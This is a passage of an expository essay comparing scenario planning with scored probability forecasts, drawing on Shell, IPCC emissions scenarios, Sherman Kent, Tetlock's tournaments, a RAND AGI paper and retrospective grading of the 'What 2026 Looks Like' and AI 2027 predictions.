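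Shell also had a way of making decisions without probabilities. Alongside the main 1973 scenarios, the planners wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, and used them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. The mineral buyer can do the same with the original figures. Buying the stockpile wastes $2 million if there is no ban, while not buying it forgoes a net saving of $6 million if there is one. A manager who wants to minimize the worst regret therefore buys the stockpile.

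At a 20% chance of a ban, however, that purchase loses $400,000 on average. The regret rule gives the same answer whether the chance is 20% or 1%. That is useful when nobody has any idea of the chance, but following the rule can be expensive when the advisor has some idea.

### The exchange in *Foresight*

In 2021, the forecasting journal *Foresight* printed an article by J. Peter Scoblic and the political scientist Philip Tetlock that proposed combining scenarios with probability forecasts, along with six commentaries by forecasting academics and practitioners. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) reports that several commentators doubted the combination could work under deep uncertainty. They distinguished risk, which people can quantify, from uncertainty, which perhaps they can't. The abstract of *Scenarios with Probabilities for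 Financial Forecasting* (Batchelor, 2021) likewise mentions "important obstacles" to attaching probabilities to uncertain events.

Not all of the commentators opposed giving probabilities. Batchelor's title pairs scenarios with probabilities, as does the title of Stefan de Kok's piece on supply planning. Finance and supply planning constantly produce new data, so it makes sense that people in those fields would be more comfortable with percentages than war planners are. Robert Fildes, another of the six, complains in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting* that scenario writers still neglect forecasting, and he finds "considerable ambiguity" about whether scenarios offer more than plausible stories.

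The mineral question falls on the uncertain side of this line, but people can still score a forecast of it. To justify leaving out a probability, a planner has to believe that informed people would score no better than equal weights on questions like this, or that even a good probability would do harm. People can test the first belief, and the answer may well differ between a twelve-month question about one ministry and a question about the world economy in 2050.

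### Readers who add their own weights

The biggest trial of unweighted scenarios was in climate research. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000, contained 40 scenarios of future emissions and gave none a probability. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* the following year. Schneider argued that policymakers need to know how likely a danger is as well as how bad it would be, and that if experts declined to estimate the likelihood, users with less knowledge would.

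Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They wrote that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, and that the future of society offers neither. Social variables also depend on each other, so an analyst who gives separate odds to birth rates, infant mortality and economic growth, and then combines them as if they were independent, will produce scenarios that make no sense.

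Some readers supplied weights at once. In *Science* in 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely to calculate a 90% range for global warming by 2100. Equal weights depend on how the writer divided up the future, even though they seem neutral. The mineral buyer who weights the advisor's three paragraphs equally gives a ban one chance in three and buys the stockpile. With the same knowledge, the advisor could have split licensing into a strict and a lenient version, which would give the ban 25%, exactly the break-even point. Splitting "no change" as well would give the ban 20%, and the buyer would hold off.

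A scenario's name can also suggest how likely it is. RCP8.5 had the highest emissions of the four main pathways in a later set of climate scenarios. Many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", which most people would take to mean the likeliest result if governments did nothing new. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that it was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. Other scientists defended its continued use, partly because total emissions up to then had stayed close to it. They were arguing about likelihood, which the IPCC's scenario writers had tried to avoid doing twenty years earlier.

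Grübler and Nakicenovic may still have been right that nobody could produce good probabilities for emissions in 2100. But when experts withheld them, readers took weights from a count of scenarios or a catchy label, and no expert was accountable for those weights.

### Whether it helps

If scenarios are meant to improve decisions, scenario planners could be judged by those decisions. Wack's articles on Shell are still standard evidence that the method works, yet they acknowledge that its influence was limited. Managers clearly enjoyed the 1972 presentations, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers were acting on them afterward. Governments that received a similar briefing responded only after the crisis had begun.

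Wack redesigned the scenarios around managers' deepest concerns and reported much greater success in 1973. But the embargo came the same year and, by Wack's account, convinced anyone who still had doubts, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in thinking came from the scenarios and how much from the news. Shell's experience before the embargo seems more typical. Most companies that write scenarios find it difficult to base real decisions on them, according to strategy+business.

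Newer research reaches favorable conclusions about scenario planning, but its details are less favorable. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a special issue of a management journal, lists benefits that earlier researchers have found, including more flexible strategies, broader thinking and more trust among participants. A team can have all of these and still choose badly. Chermack and colleagues, who include Schoemaker, also concede that the method is "somewhat elusive to define and measure".

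Wade and colleagues read the public reports of 24 large Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate change. Many treated scenarios as a formality. Most said little about their assumptions or how the scenarios had informed strategy, and only some identified a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management. The temperatures and data behind the scenarios varied so much that investors could hardly compare the companies, and this variation let companies pick the futures that suited them. Public reports are an imperfect guide to what happens in a boardroom, but a company that had changed its plans would have had good reason to mention it.

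In the other study, González and Heracleous describe how a team at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote three scenarios after a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. The scenarios took account of commercial and foreign spaceflight. Many of the center's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. Over the following years, the center nevertheless adopted the team's idea that it could act as an integrator between NASA and outside partners, and went on to form alliances and appoint a chief technologist.

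The lead researcher, who had spent more than thirty years at NASA, credits the scenarios for this. That could be correct, but NASA would have had reasons to work with commercial companies once they could do the job, and there is no second space center that went without scenarios for comparison. The retreat is easier to interpret. The leaders received scenarios without probabilities and promptly decided for themselves which ones were unrealistic. If the team and the leaders had each written down a probability for commercial human spaceflight by a certain year, they would at least have had a date on which to settle their disagreement.

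Figures on how often organizations revisit their signposts are scarce. Wack's "no more than a third" is the closest, but it measures whether managers acted on the scenarios at all.

### Advice on AI policy in 2026

RAND, where Kahn once worked, returned to the subject in April 2026 with *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The paper advises the US government on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It recommends treating forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for early AGI as they already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on its probability.

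The evidence Sarma and colleagues present is good reason to distrust any single date. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033 in roughly six years. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A government that had planned around the 2020 Metaculus forecast would have had to replace its plans. Sarma and colleagues therefore favor measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise inside government and the ability to test AI systems.

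They also object that a government given only a 20% chance of an event can't tell whether its own actions would change that chance. How much this matters depends on the decision. The mineral buyer's stockpile has no effect on the ministry, so the buyer needs only the 20% figure to decide. A buyer considering lobbying the ministry needs both the chance of a ban with lobbying and the chance without it. Sarma and colleagues ask for conditional forecasts of this kind.

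The authors want planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, but a government can't afford to prepare for every scenario that qualifies. Deciding where to stop requires at least a rough idea of which scenarios are more likely. The authors partly acknowledge this weakness when they warn that fear of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

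They recommend using signposts as concrete triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI systems completing software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They advise against having these signposts set off a policy automatically. They point out that AI had already passed professional exams and exhausted tests that were supposed to last for years, yet no single milestone had changed policy dramatically. They take this as a sign that people can't specify thresholds well in advance. The same pattern would also be expected if nobody had committed to doing anything when a signpost appeared.

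Language models wrote most of the paper's first drafts, but human researchers supplied the outlines, directed the work and checked it, so the paper's preference for scenarios isn't evidence of what the models would have advised on their own. The paper also calls for forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with standard resolution criteria, and for giving more weight to forecasters who do well, so it isn't using scenarios to avoid being scored. As one example, it cites an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters both badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests such as a set of mathematics problems. By the second year, the machine learning researchers had become better calibrated. Steinhardt could measure both the error and the improvement because the forecasters had written down probabilities.

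## What forecasting tournaments showed about pundits and scenarios

Steinhardt's forecasters left a record that others could check. Professional commentators on politics and markets rarely do, and even their plainest predictions can be hard to mark right or wrong. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, a radio segment about pundits, plays a clip of a man who expects Ben Bernanke to take over the Federal Reserve in February 2006, lower interest rates and set off a stock market boom. Bernanke raised rates three times by the end of June, and US shares rose by about 14% that year. The pundit was wrong about interest rates, but it's unclear whether he was right about the boom because he didn't say how large a rise would count as one.

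### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, CIA analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that produced the estimate, what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he put the odds at about 65%. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much less. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their figures ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

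So the people responsible for the sentence didn't agree on what it meant. The attack never came, so on the yes/no Brier score, the board member who put the odds at 20% would have scored 0.04, Kent 0.42 and the member who put them at 80% 0.64. Nobody can score the estimate itself, because they had all approved the same words with different odds in mind.

A similar phrase misled President Kennedy ten years later. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but told Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

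Kent's remedy was a table that tied five phrases to numbers, from "almost certain" at 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" at 75%, give or take 12, down to "almost certainly not" at 7%. Some colleagues pasted the table on their office walls and others laughed at it. Kent called his opponents "poets" because they thought a writer on speculative matters could only convey a general sense. He conceded that they had a point, since many readers are poets too and will miss the precision however careful the writer is. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

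For important events that analysts could neither rule out nor put odds on, Kent recommended the word "possible", with no adjective, as a signal to make contingency plans. He also described, without disapproval, a practice much like listing signposts. Analysts facing an impossible question would name the "ifs" on which the answer depended and leave them open, hoping the reader would watch them and make the estimate when more was known.

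Kent, who spent years trying to get his colleagues to state odds, comes close here to the scenario planners' case. But he thought impossible questions were rare. Analysts usually faced "the difficult but not impossible estimate", and he saw them use, consciously or not, wording that seemed to convey something definite while relieving them of responsibility for it.

Kent gave no test for telling an impossible question from a difficult one. One practical test is to have many people give numerical answers to such questions and see whether they do better than guessing.

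### Twenty years of expert predictions

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005, new edition 2017) reports a test of this kind. According to WNYC Studios, Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and had analyzed more than 82,000 predictions by 2003. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. Each rating counted as one prediction, so the experts answered about 27,000 questions.

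Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates the things that happen from the things that don't. He then compared them with people who knew less and with simple rules. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review that shares the book's title, gives the results:

- The average expert barely beat random guessing.
- Experts did better than undergraduates, but about the same as well-informed professionals from other fields.
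- They beat or tied some simple algorithms, and lost badly to statistical models that predicted each quantity from its own past and from related data.

The experts did poorly partly because they predicted too much change. Suppose a government changes its export rules in one year out of ten. Someone who knows only this and predicts a 10% chance every year would average a Brier score of 0.09. An expert who follows the ministry closely but overestimates the chance of change, predicting 30% every year, would average 0.13, which is worse because lower scores are better.

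The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the test was unfairly hard on experts, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. His objection has some merit, because random guessing does better when someone has already narrowed the possibilities to three sensible outcomes. Experts would also have looked better on a test full of easy questions, such as whether France would still have an army in five years. But the comparison with professionals from other fields doesn't have this problem, because both groups answered the same questions.

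Some experts did consistently better than others. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain the world with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones and doubt all of them a little. Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination. They also learned more from mistakes, changing their beliefs after a surprise by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If the rule required lowering a probability from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would lower it to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

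The experts most prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident. LeCompte adds that the public, which can seldom check forecasters' records, judges them by things like fame and how detailed their scenarios are, which may be associated with lower accuracy.

### What experts said after a miss

When experts had put a high probability on something that didn't happen, they often refused to accept that they had been wrong. Tetlock sorted their explanations into seven kinds. The examples here use a hypothetical analyst who gave the mineral ban a 90% chance in a year when the country did nothing.

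| Defense | What the analyst might say |
|---|---|
| The test was unfair | "I was assuming the trade talks would fail, and they didn't." |
| An outside shock intervened | "An earthquake closed the port, so there was nothing left to ban." |
| It almost happened | "The ministry had already drafted the decree." |
| Only the timing was off | "The ban is coming next spring." |
| Nobody can predict such things | "That ministry is a black box." |
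| It was the right mistake to make | "Better a false alarm than an empty warehouse." |
| It was bad luck | "I did say there was a 10% chance of no ban." |

Some of these defenses will be true. An analyst who is right to say 90% will still be wrong one time in ten, and the ministry may well have drafted a decree. Tetlock was suspicious because people used the defenses selectively. Hedgehogs relied on them more than foxes did after serious mistakes, and experts who wanted credit for their own near misses didn't give it to their rivals.

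Tetlock also tried giving partial credit for forecasts that experts claimed were nearly right. This helped hedgehogs more than foxes because hedgehogs had more misses to explain, but they caught up only when the credit was implausibly large.

Resolution criteria that include a deadline settle in advance any argument about timing. An analyst who makes a forecast conditional on trade talks failing isn't accountable for it if the talks succeed. Someone who writes three scenarios without assigning them probabilities doesn't need any of the seven defenses, because there is no forecast to defend.

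### When the probabilities add up to more than one

Tetlock tested whether scenario exercises could help hedgehogs, since the exercises make people think about futures they would otherwise dismiss. He had experts work through scenarios and give probabilities. LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, especially if it involved change, and that extra detail strengthened the effect. Experts' probabilities for the alternatives then added up to well over 100%, although only one could happen.

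The mechanism is called unpacking. Asked for the overall chance of a ban, the purchasing manager thinks of one or two ways it could come about and says 20%. Suppose somebody then asks separately about a ban whose main reason is a trade dispute, one meant to save ore for domestic factories, one on national security grounds and one after a mining accident cuts output. Each of these is easy to picture once it has a description, and few people will give a story they can picture only 2%. The manager says 12%, 10%, 8% and 6%, which makes 36%. Doing the same with the other two outcomes might give this:

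| | Before unpacking | After unpacking | After rescaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| Licensing | 50% | 60% | 46% |
| No change | 30% | 34% | 26% |
| Total | 100% | 130% | 100% |

Dividing every probability by 1.3 makes them add up to 100% again, but the ban keeps part of its increase, because there were fewer stories to tell about "no change" and its probability rose less. The stockpile is worth buying if the probability of a ban is above 25%, so the manager now buys it without having learned anything new about the country.

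A defender of scenarios could reply that the manager's first answer was the mistake, since the manager may have forgotten about mining accidents, and that 28% is an improvement. The sums show only that the two sets of answers are inconsistent, not which is more accurate. LeCompte describes limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate. This fits the study's other findings that experts already predicted too much change and that the exercises most inflated the probabilities of scenarios involving change.

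Scenario exercises misled foxes more than hedgehogs, even though foxes had the better forecasting record. When Tetlock's experts saw that their probability estimates were incoherent, hedgehogs tended to return to what they had thought before the exercise, while foxes moved toward the proportions the scenarios had suggested.

Scenarios did help with hindsight bias, which leads people who know how events turned out to remember having expected them. Experts who worked through alternative versions of the past recalled their old forecasts somewhat more accurately.

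When scenarios come without probabilities, readers assign their own, as they did with the IPCC's scenarios. These experiments suggest that vivid paragraphs from an AI advisor could raise the probabilities readers assign to all three futures.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament on world events. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five research teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, generally about events between a month and a year away. One question in the list published by Moore, Swift and colleagues was whether the six-party talks, which included North Korea and the United States, would formally resume in 2011.

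Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The project randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups and gave some about an hour of training on topics like base rates (how often similar events have happened before). Each year it named the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". They generally stayed ahead of other participants in later years, which luck alone wouldn't explain.

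Friedman and colleagues report average Brier scores from the project's data of 0.189 for untrained people working alone, 0.136 for trained groups and 0.093 for superforecasters. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The project had picked the superforecasters for their earlier results, so their score shows how good the best people were, not what training can do for everyone. Training had a smaller effect. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, cites a study in which untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing, and forecasters with an hour of training were 41% more accurate.

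Good Judgment's aggregated forecasts also did well against its rivals. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the forecasts' average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the control group, the competing teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The three were describing their own success, but IARPA had collected and scored the forecasts.

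The project also tried to teach scenario thinking. In one training module, it encouraged forecasters to imagine more futures, but warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than one. This approach treats the incoherence in Tetlock's earlier experiments as an error people can learn to avoid, and scenarios as a step toward a forecast.

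One can object that IARPA chose questions that suited the method, and Tetlock and colleagues agree that it did so deliberately. Each question needed a clear answer within months, and the organizers wanted events they judged to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Questions that everybody gets right, or that nobody can do better than guess at, don't help identify good forecasters. Because of this selection, the scores don't carry over to every question a government might ask. But the list included wars, elections and nuclear tests, which many people had thought too complex for useful percentages. The mineral question, with its twelve-month deadline and an estimated 20% chance of a ban, would have fitted in quite well.

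### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues used the project's data to measure what is lost when a vague phrase replaces a percentage. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes/no questions, sorted them into the categories that intelligence reports use, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and scored them again.

The coarsest scheme has two categories, because phrases like "we judge that" tell the reader only that something is more likely than not. It rounds forecasts of 5% and 45% both to 25%. The next scheme has three categories, for low, medium and high confidence. The other two have seven each, with labels such as "unlikely" and "very likely". One spaces its categories equally, and the other is the official US list of 2015, which has narrow categories near 0% and 100%. The table shows how much rounding increases the Brier score.

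| Categories | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, official list | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven, equal width | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The 562% is the average of the percentage changes on each question, not the change in the superforecasters' average score. A 562% rise in that score would take it from 0.093 to about 0.6, which is higher than any forecast can score under that rounding. Very good scores are close to zero, so even a small increase can be a large percentage change. A 97% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.0009. Rounded to 75%, it scores 0.0625, which is still good but about 69 times as large. The medians better show what happens on an ordinary question.

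Even so, the results clearly show that using only two or three categories discards much of what forecasters know, and that the best forecasters lose the most information. Seven well-chosen categories with published definitions lose very little information for most forecasters. An AI advisor that wrote "unlikely" and attached Kent's table, or a better one, would lose much less information than one that wrote "we judge that".

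An answer that lists scenarios without probabilities is coarser than anything in the study. On a yes/no question, it leaves the whole range from 0% to 100% open, and the midpoint of 50% scores 0.25. In the project's data, that is 63% worse than the average for typical forecasters and 169% worse than the average for superforecasters. This comparison is an extrapolation, and it assumes the reader has no prior view. A manager who already has a rough idea of the chances would lose less accuracy, unless the scenarios had first made everything look more likely.

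Nobody in the tournament answered in words, so the study compares numbers with rounded numbers. This probably understates how much information words lose, because it assumes a reader who knows exactly where each category begins and ends, while Kent's board couldn't agree on the meaning of a phrase it had written. But having to produce a number may change how people think. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals and found that people who made their own estimates in numbers were more overconfident, particularly if they were poor forecasters. Decision-makers who received numbers, however, became more cautious about risky actions and more willing to gather information, the opposite of what critics of false precision had feared.

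The forecasts in the rounding study were made an average of 76 days before the question closed. The loss persisted in the longer-range forecasts in the data, but even those covered only months. The results therefore give the mineral buyer some guidance on a twelve-month question but very little on a twenty-year strategy.

The ability to make fine distinctions in probability was correlated with practice, training and teamwork, but education and skill with numbers made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for overall accuracy. If that holds outside the tournament, the intelligence analysts Kent called poets could also learn to make these distinctions.

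### Reasons, and readers who ignore the numbers

A manager who reads only that a ban has a 20% chance can't see which facts the figure depends on or what would change it. Three paragraphs of scenarios would at least give some reasons.

Forecasting tournaments discourage long analysis of any one question. They need dozens of questions to separate skill from luck, and a contestant who spent ten hours on each of 40 questions would need ten working weeks. Contestants do better to make a sensible quick estimate and move on. When a panel of excellent forecasters publishes its forecasts on an important question, readers often get just the median and a few lines of comment.

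Tournament organizers who score forecasts can also ask for written explanations. According to fp21, the better groups in forecasting research wrote longer explanations than the others. An advisor can give both percentages and explanations, and the track record of the percentages then gives readers some reason to trust or distrust the explanations.

People in charge often don't use the probabilities they are given. In a talk published by Edge (2015), Tetlock described a meeting at which President Obama's advisers estimated the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound in Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from about 35% to 95%, with a median of 75%. Obama said it seemed like a coin flip, "50-50", in effect treating all the estimates as one category, and the meeting went on from there. fp21 likewise finds that policymakers often ignore predictions, and that better accuracy doesn't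 guarantee better policy.

Low uptake is a fair criticism of tournaments as a way to improve decisions, but scenarios had much the same problem at Shell and NASA. When a decision-maker ignores a numerical forecast, somebody can still score it later and at least learn whether ignoring it was a mistake.

### Rare events and distant years

In 2022, the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb and several co-authors attacked the whole program, calling superforecasting a "masquerade". They argued that people can learn nothing about the rare catastrophes that matter most from contests about ordinary events.

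Tetlock and colleagues replied that they had never set out to forecast catastrophes, and conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink toward zero as events get rarer. Suppose, for example, that one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. If the first is right, there is still a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the second gets the better score. On average, the second forecaster's Brier score would be worse by less than 0.0001 per question, but a planner who believed that forecaster would expect only a tenth as much damage as they should. Logarithmic scoring penalizes a forecaster more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that happens, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a disaster to occur.

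Tetlock and colleagues also reply to Taleb's group that choosing which disasters to guard against already takes a judgment of probability. Taleb's group wants society to take precautions against certain systemic risks without first agreeing on how likely they are. RAND recommends much the same for early AGI, and one could give it the same answer. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in the fall of 2019 after raising his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether he would have been more likely to act if the people briefing him had had a track record.

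*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is the one study with results for forecasts over decades. It uses questions that experts answered in 1988 and 1997 for the *Expert Political Judgment* research, and that had fully resolved only by 2022. The questions asked whether countries' borders would change and whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time.

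So some people knew something about the world 25 years ahead. But the researchers had picked subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance, and so few changes happened that a single event could alter the overall result. The experts' advantage grew when the researchers recalculated the results as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared when they recalculated them as if there had been a nuclear war.

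There is even less evidence for scenario methods. fp21 found strong support for forecasting by trained human judges but little for foresight, its term for scanning for trends and working through scenarios. It calls this lack of support "a yellow light, not a red one", because people in the field have shown little interest in testing their methods.

Tournaments can test a distant scenario only through its signposts. Suppose one of the mineral buyer's scenarios has the exporting country processing all its own ore by 2045. Nobody can score that for years, but forecasters can give a probability that the country will start building at least three processing plants by the end of next year. A forecaster who is consistently right about questions like this evidently understands the country's industrial plans. But their scores won't show whether starting those plants makes the 2045 scenario any more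 likely, so the buyer has to take that link on trust.

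## Attempts to grade published scenarios after the fact

Some published scenarios have already reached their dates and can be graded, unlike one set in 2045. The most useful are about AI, because a few writers have described its near future year by year, in enough detail for others to check. People, rather than AI advisors, wrote these scenarios. Each follows more or less a single path, which makes it easier to grade than the three paragraphs on the mineral, one of which was always likely to come close.

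### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story with a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. In 2025 a reader went through the sections for 2022 to 2024, wrote down everything that could pass for a prediction, and gave each one a verdict. The reader's published totals are 19 correct, 8 ambiguous or partly correct and 6 wrong, which makes 33 claims and not the stated 35. The yearly figures do add up to 35:

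| Verdict | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly correct | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Overall, 54% of the claims were fully correct. The share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when a scenario gets further from its starting point.

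That is impressive for something written in 2021, but the verdicts are rough. The reader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Some claims, such as "The hype is building" for 2022, had no measure attached. Even a numerical claim was hard to grade. The reader ranked Kokotajlo's prediction that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations among the best, but cited a model that had used about a fourteenth as many. Someone else pointed out a model at 3 × 10²⁵, which fits much better. The reader also thought a passage about AI hype fading in 2024 was one of the worst misses, while another commenter thought it was exactly right.

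Because an obvious prediction deserves little credit, the reader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). These ratings stand in for the probabilities that Kokotajlo didn't give. But the reader already knew what had happened, so hindsight bias may have affected the ratings. The reader also changed several scores after consulting Eli Lifland, a co-author of Kokotajlo's next scenario.

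The reader then tried using o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025, to do the job. It was fairly good at finding predictions. It listed 29, and the reader accepted 23, including two that the reader had missed. But it sometimes combined several predictions into one, and it added a date of 2030, which wasn't in the text, to a passage about China's plans for Taiwan. It also missed statements that something would not happen, such as that AIs would not deceive people in clever ways.

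The model was worse at judging the predictions. On a scale where 0 is wrong, 1 is ambiguous and 2 is right, its verdicts differed from the reader's by 0.75 on average. Based on the reader's counts for 2022 and 2023, the years used in the trial, marking every claim as right would have given an average difference of only about 0.47. The model had no web search and its knowledge cutoff was October 2023, so this result is a poor guide to what a current model could do. Even with those limits, it should not have graded a prediction about 2030, but it did.

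### The author's own review

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about how the story had held up. Some predictions were wrong only about timing. US restrictions on chip exports to China came in 2022 instead of 2024, and an AI that was good at the board game Diplomacy came in 2022 instead of 2025. Other predictions were wrong in substance. Kokotajlo had expected AI propaganda to help drive political groups onto separate internets. He had also expected language models to become agents by learning to play games, but developers trained them on coding, mathematics and web research instead.

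Kokotajlo couldn't grade everything. The story had the chip shortage easing in 2024 as new factories opened. Kokotajlo thinks this was too optimistic, but told Collier that the predictions were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge how wrong or right they were". Kokotajlo counts the propaganda claim as a miss, but also thinks the effect could be as large as predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. Putting a number in the story would not have helped unless somebody outside the bot farms could measure the effect.

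Kokotajlo also told Collier that a complete story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. If 35 independent claims each have a 90% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is only about 2.5%. A grader therefore has to score individual claims rather than the whole story, and the result depends on which sentences the grader counts as claims.

### *AI 2027* and the pace of progress

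The sequel, *AI 2027*, was easier to check. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and they tried to be as quantitative as they could. In their story, AI takes over the coding at a leading AI company early in 2027. This speeds up the company's research so much that it has superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, around the end of that year. The story has two endings, called "race" and "slowdown".

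In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the parts of its scenario *AI 2027* that covered 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantitative prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that the quantity moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. Overall, the group estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

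This is a sensible way to treat timing. An analyst who says "the ban is coming next spring" after a miss is asking for the miss to be forgiven. With a multiplier, being late costs something, and the cost is proportional to the delay. The authors can then use the multiplier to move the rest of the scenario's dates. These are some of the predictions they could check:

| Claim | In the scenario | In reality |
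|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test on real programming problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The scenario's programming prediction was clearly wrong. The best score on SWE-bench was 72% when the scenario came out, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The revenue prediction was close but slightly too low. Forecasters surveyed about AI progress in 2025 were also too optimistic about SWE-bench. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. The scenario therefore missed by more than they did on SWE-bench, by 10.5 points compared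 with 7, but came closer on revenue.

The 65% depends on how the authors combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. Across all 15, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors consider computing power less central than what AI can do, so they preferred to average within categories first, which gives 58% to 66%. Their choice makes the scenario look worse, so it is hard to call self-serving. In the story, AI progress takes off at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 84% of the pace, the takeoff would begin in May 2027, and at 58% it would begin 11 months later, in April 2028.

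A multiplier is also only informative if its starting point is correct. The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a newsletter that had picked out this figure, one of the authors replied that it was low mainly because the team now thought AI had been helping less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed. By the end of the year, AI was giving researchers roughly the speedup that the scenario had assumed for the beginning, so nearly all of the year's real progress went into reaching the assumed starting level.

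The authors' predictions about "time horizons" have a similar problem. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete with a given success rate. From April 2025, coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they had shown readers, which contained an error. Readers could see only the graph, so it seems fairer to grade the predictions on the 0.66 figure.

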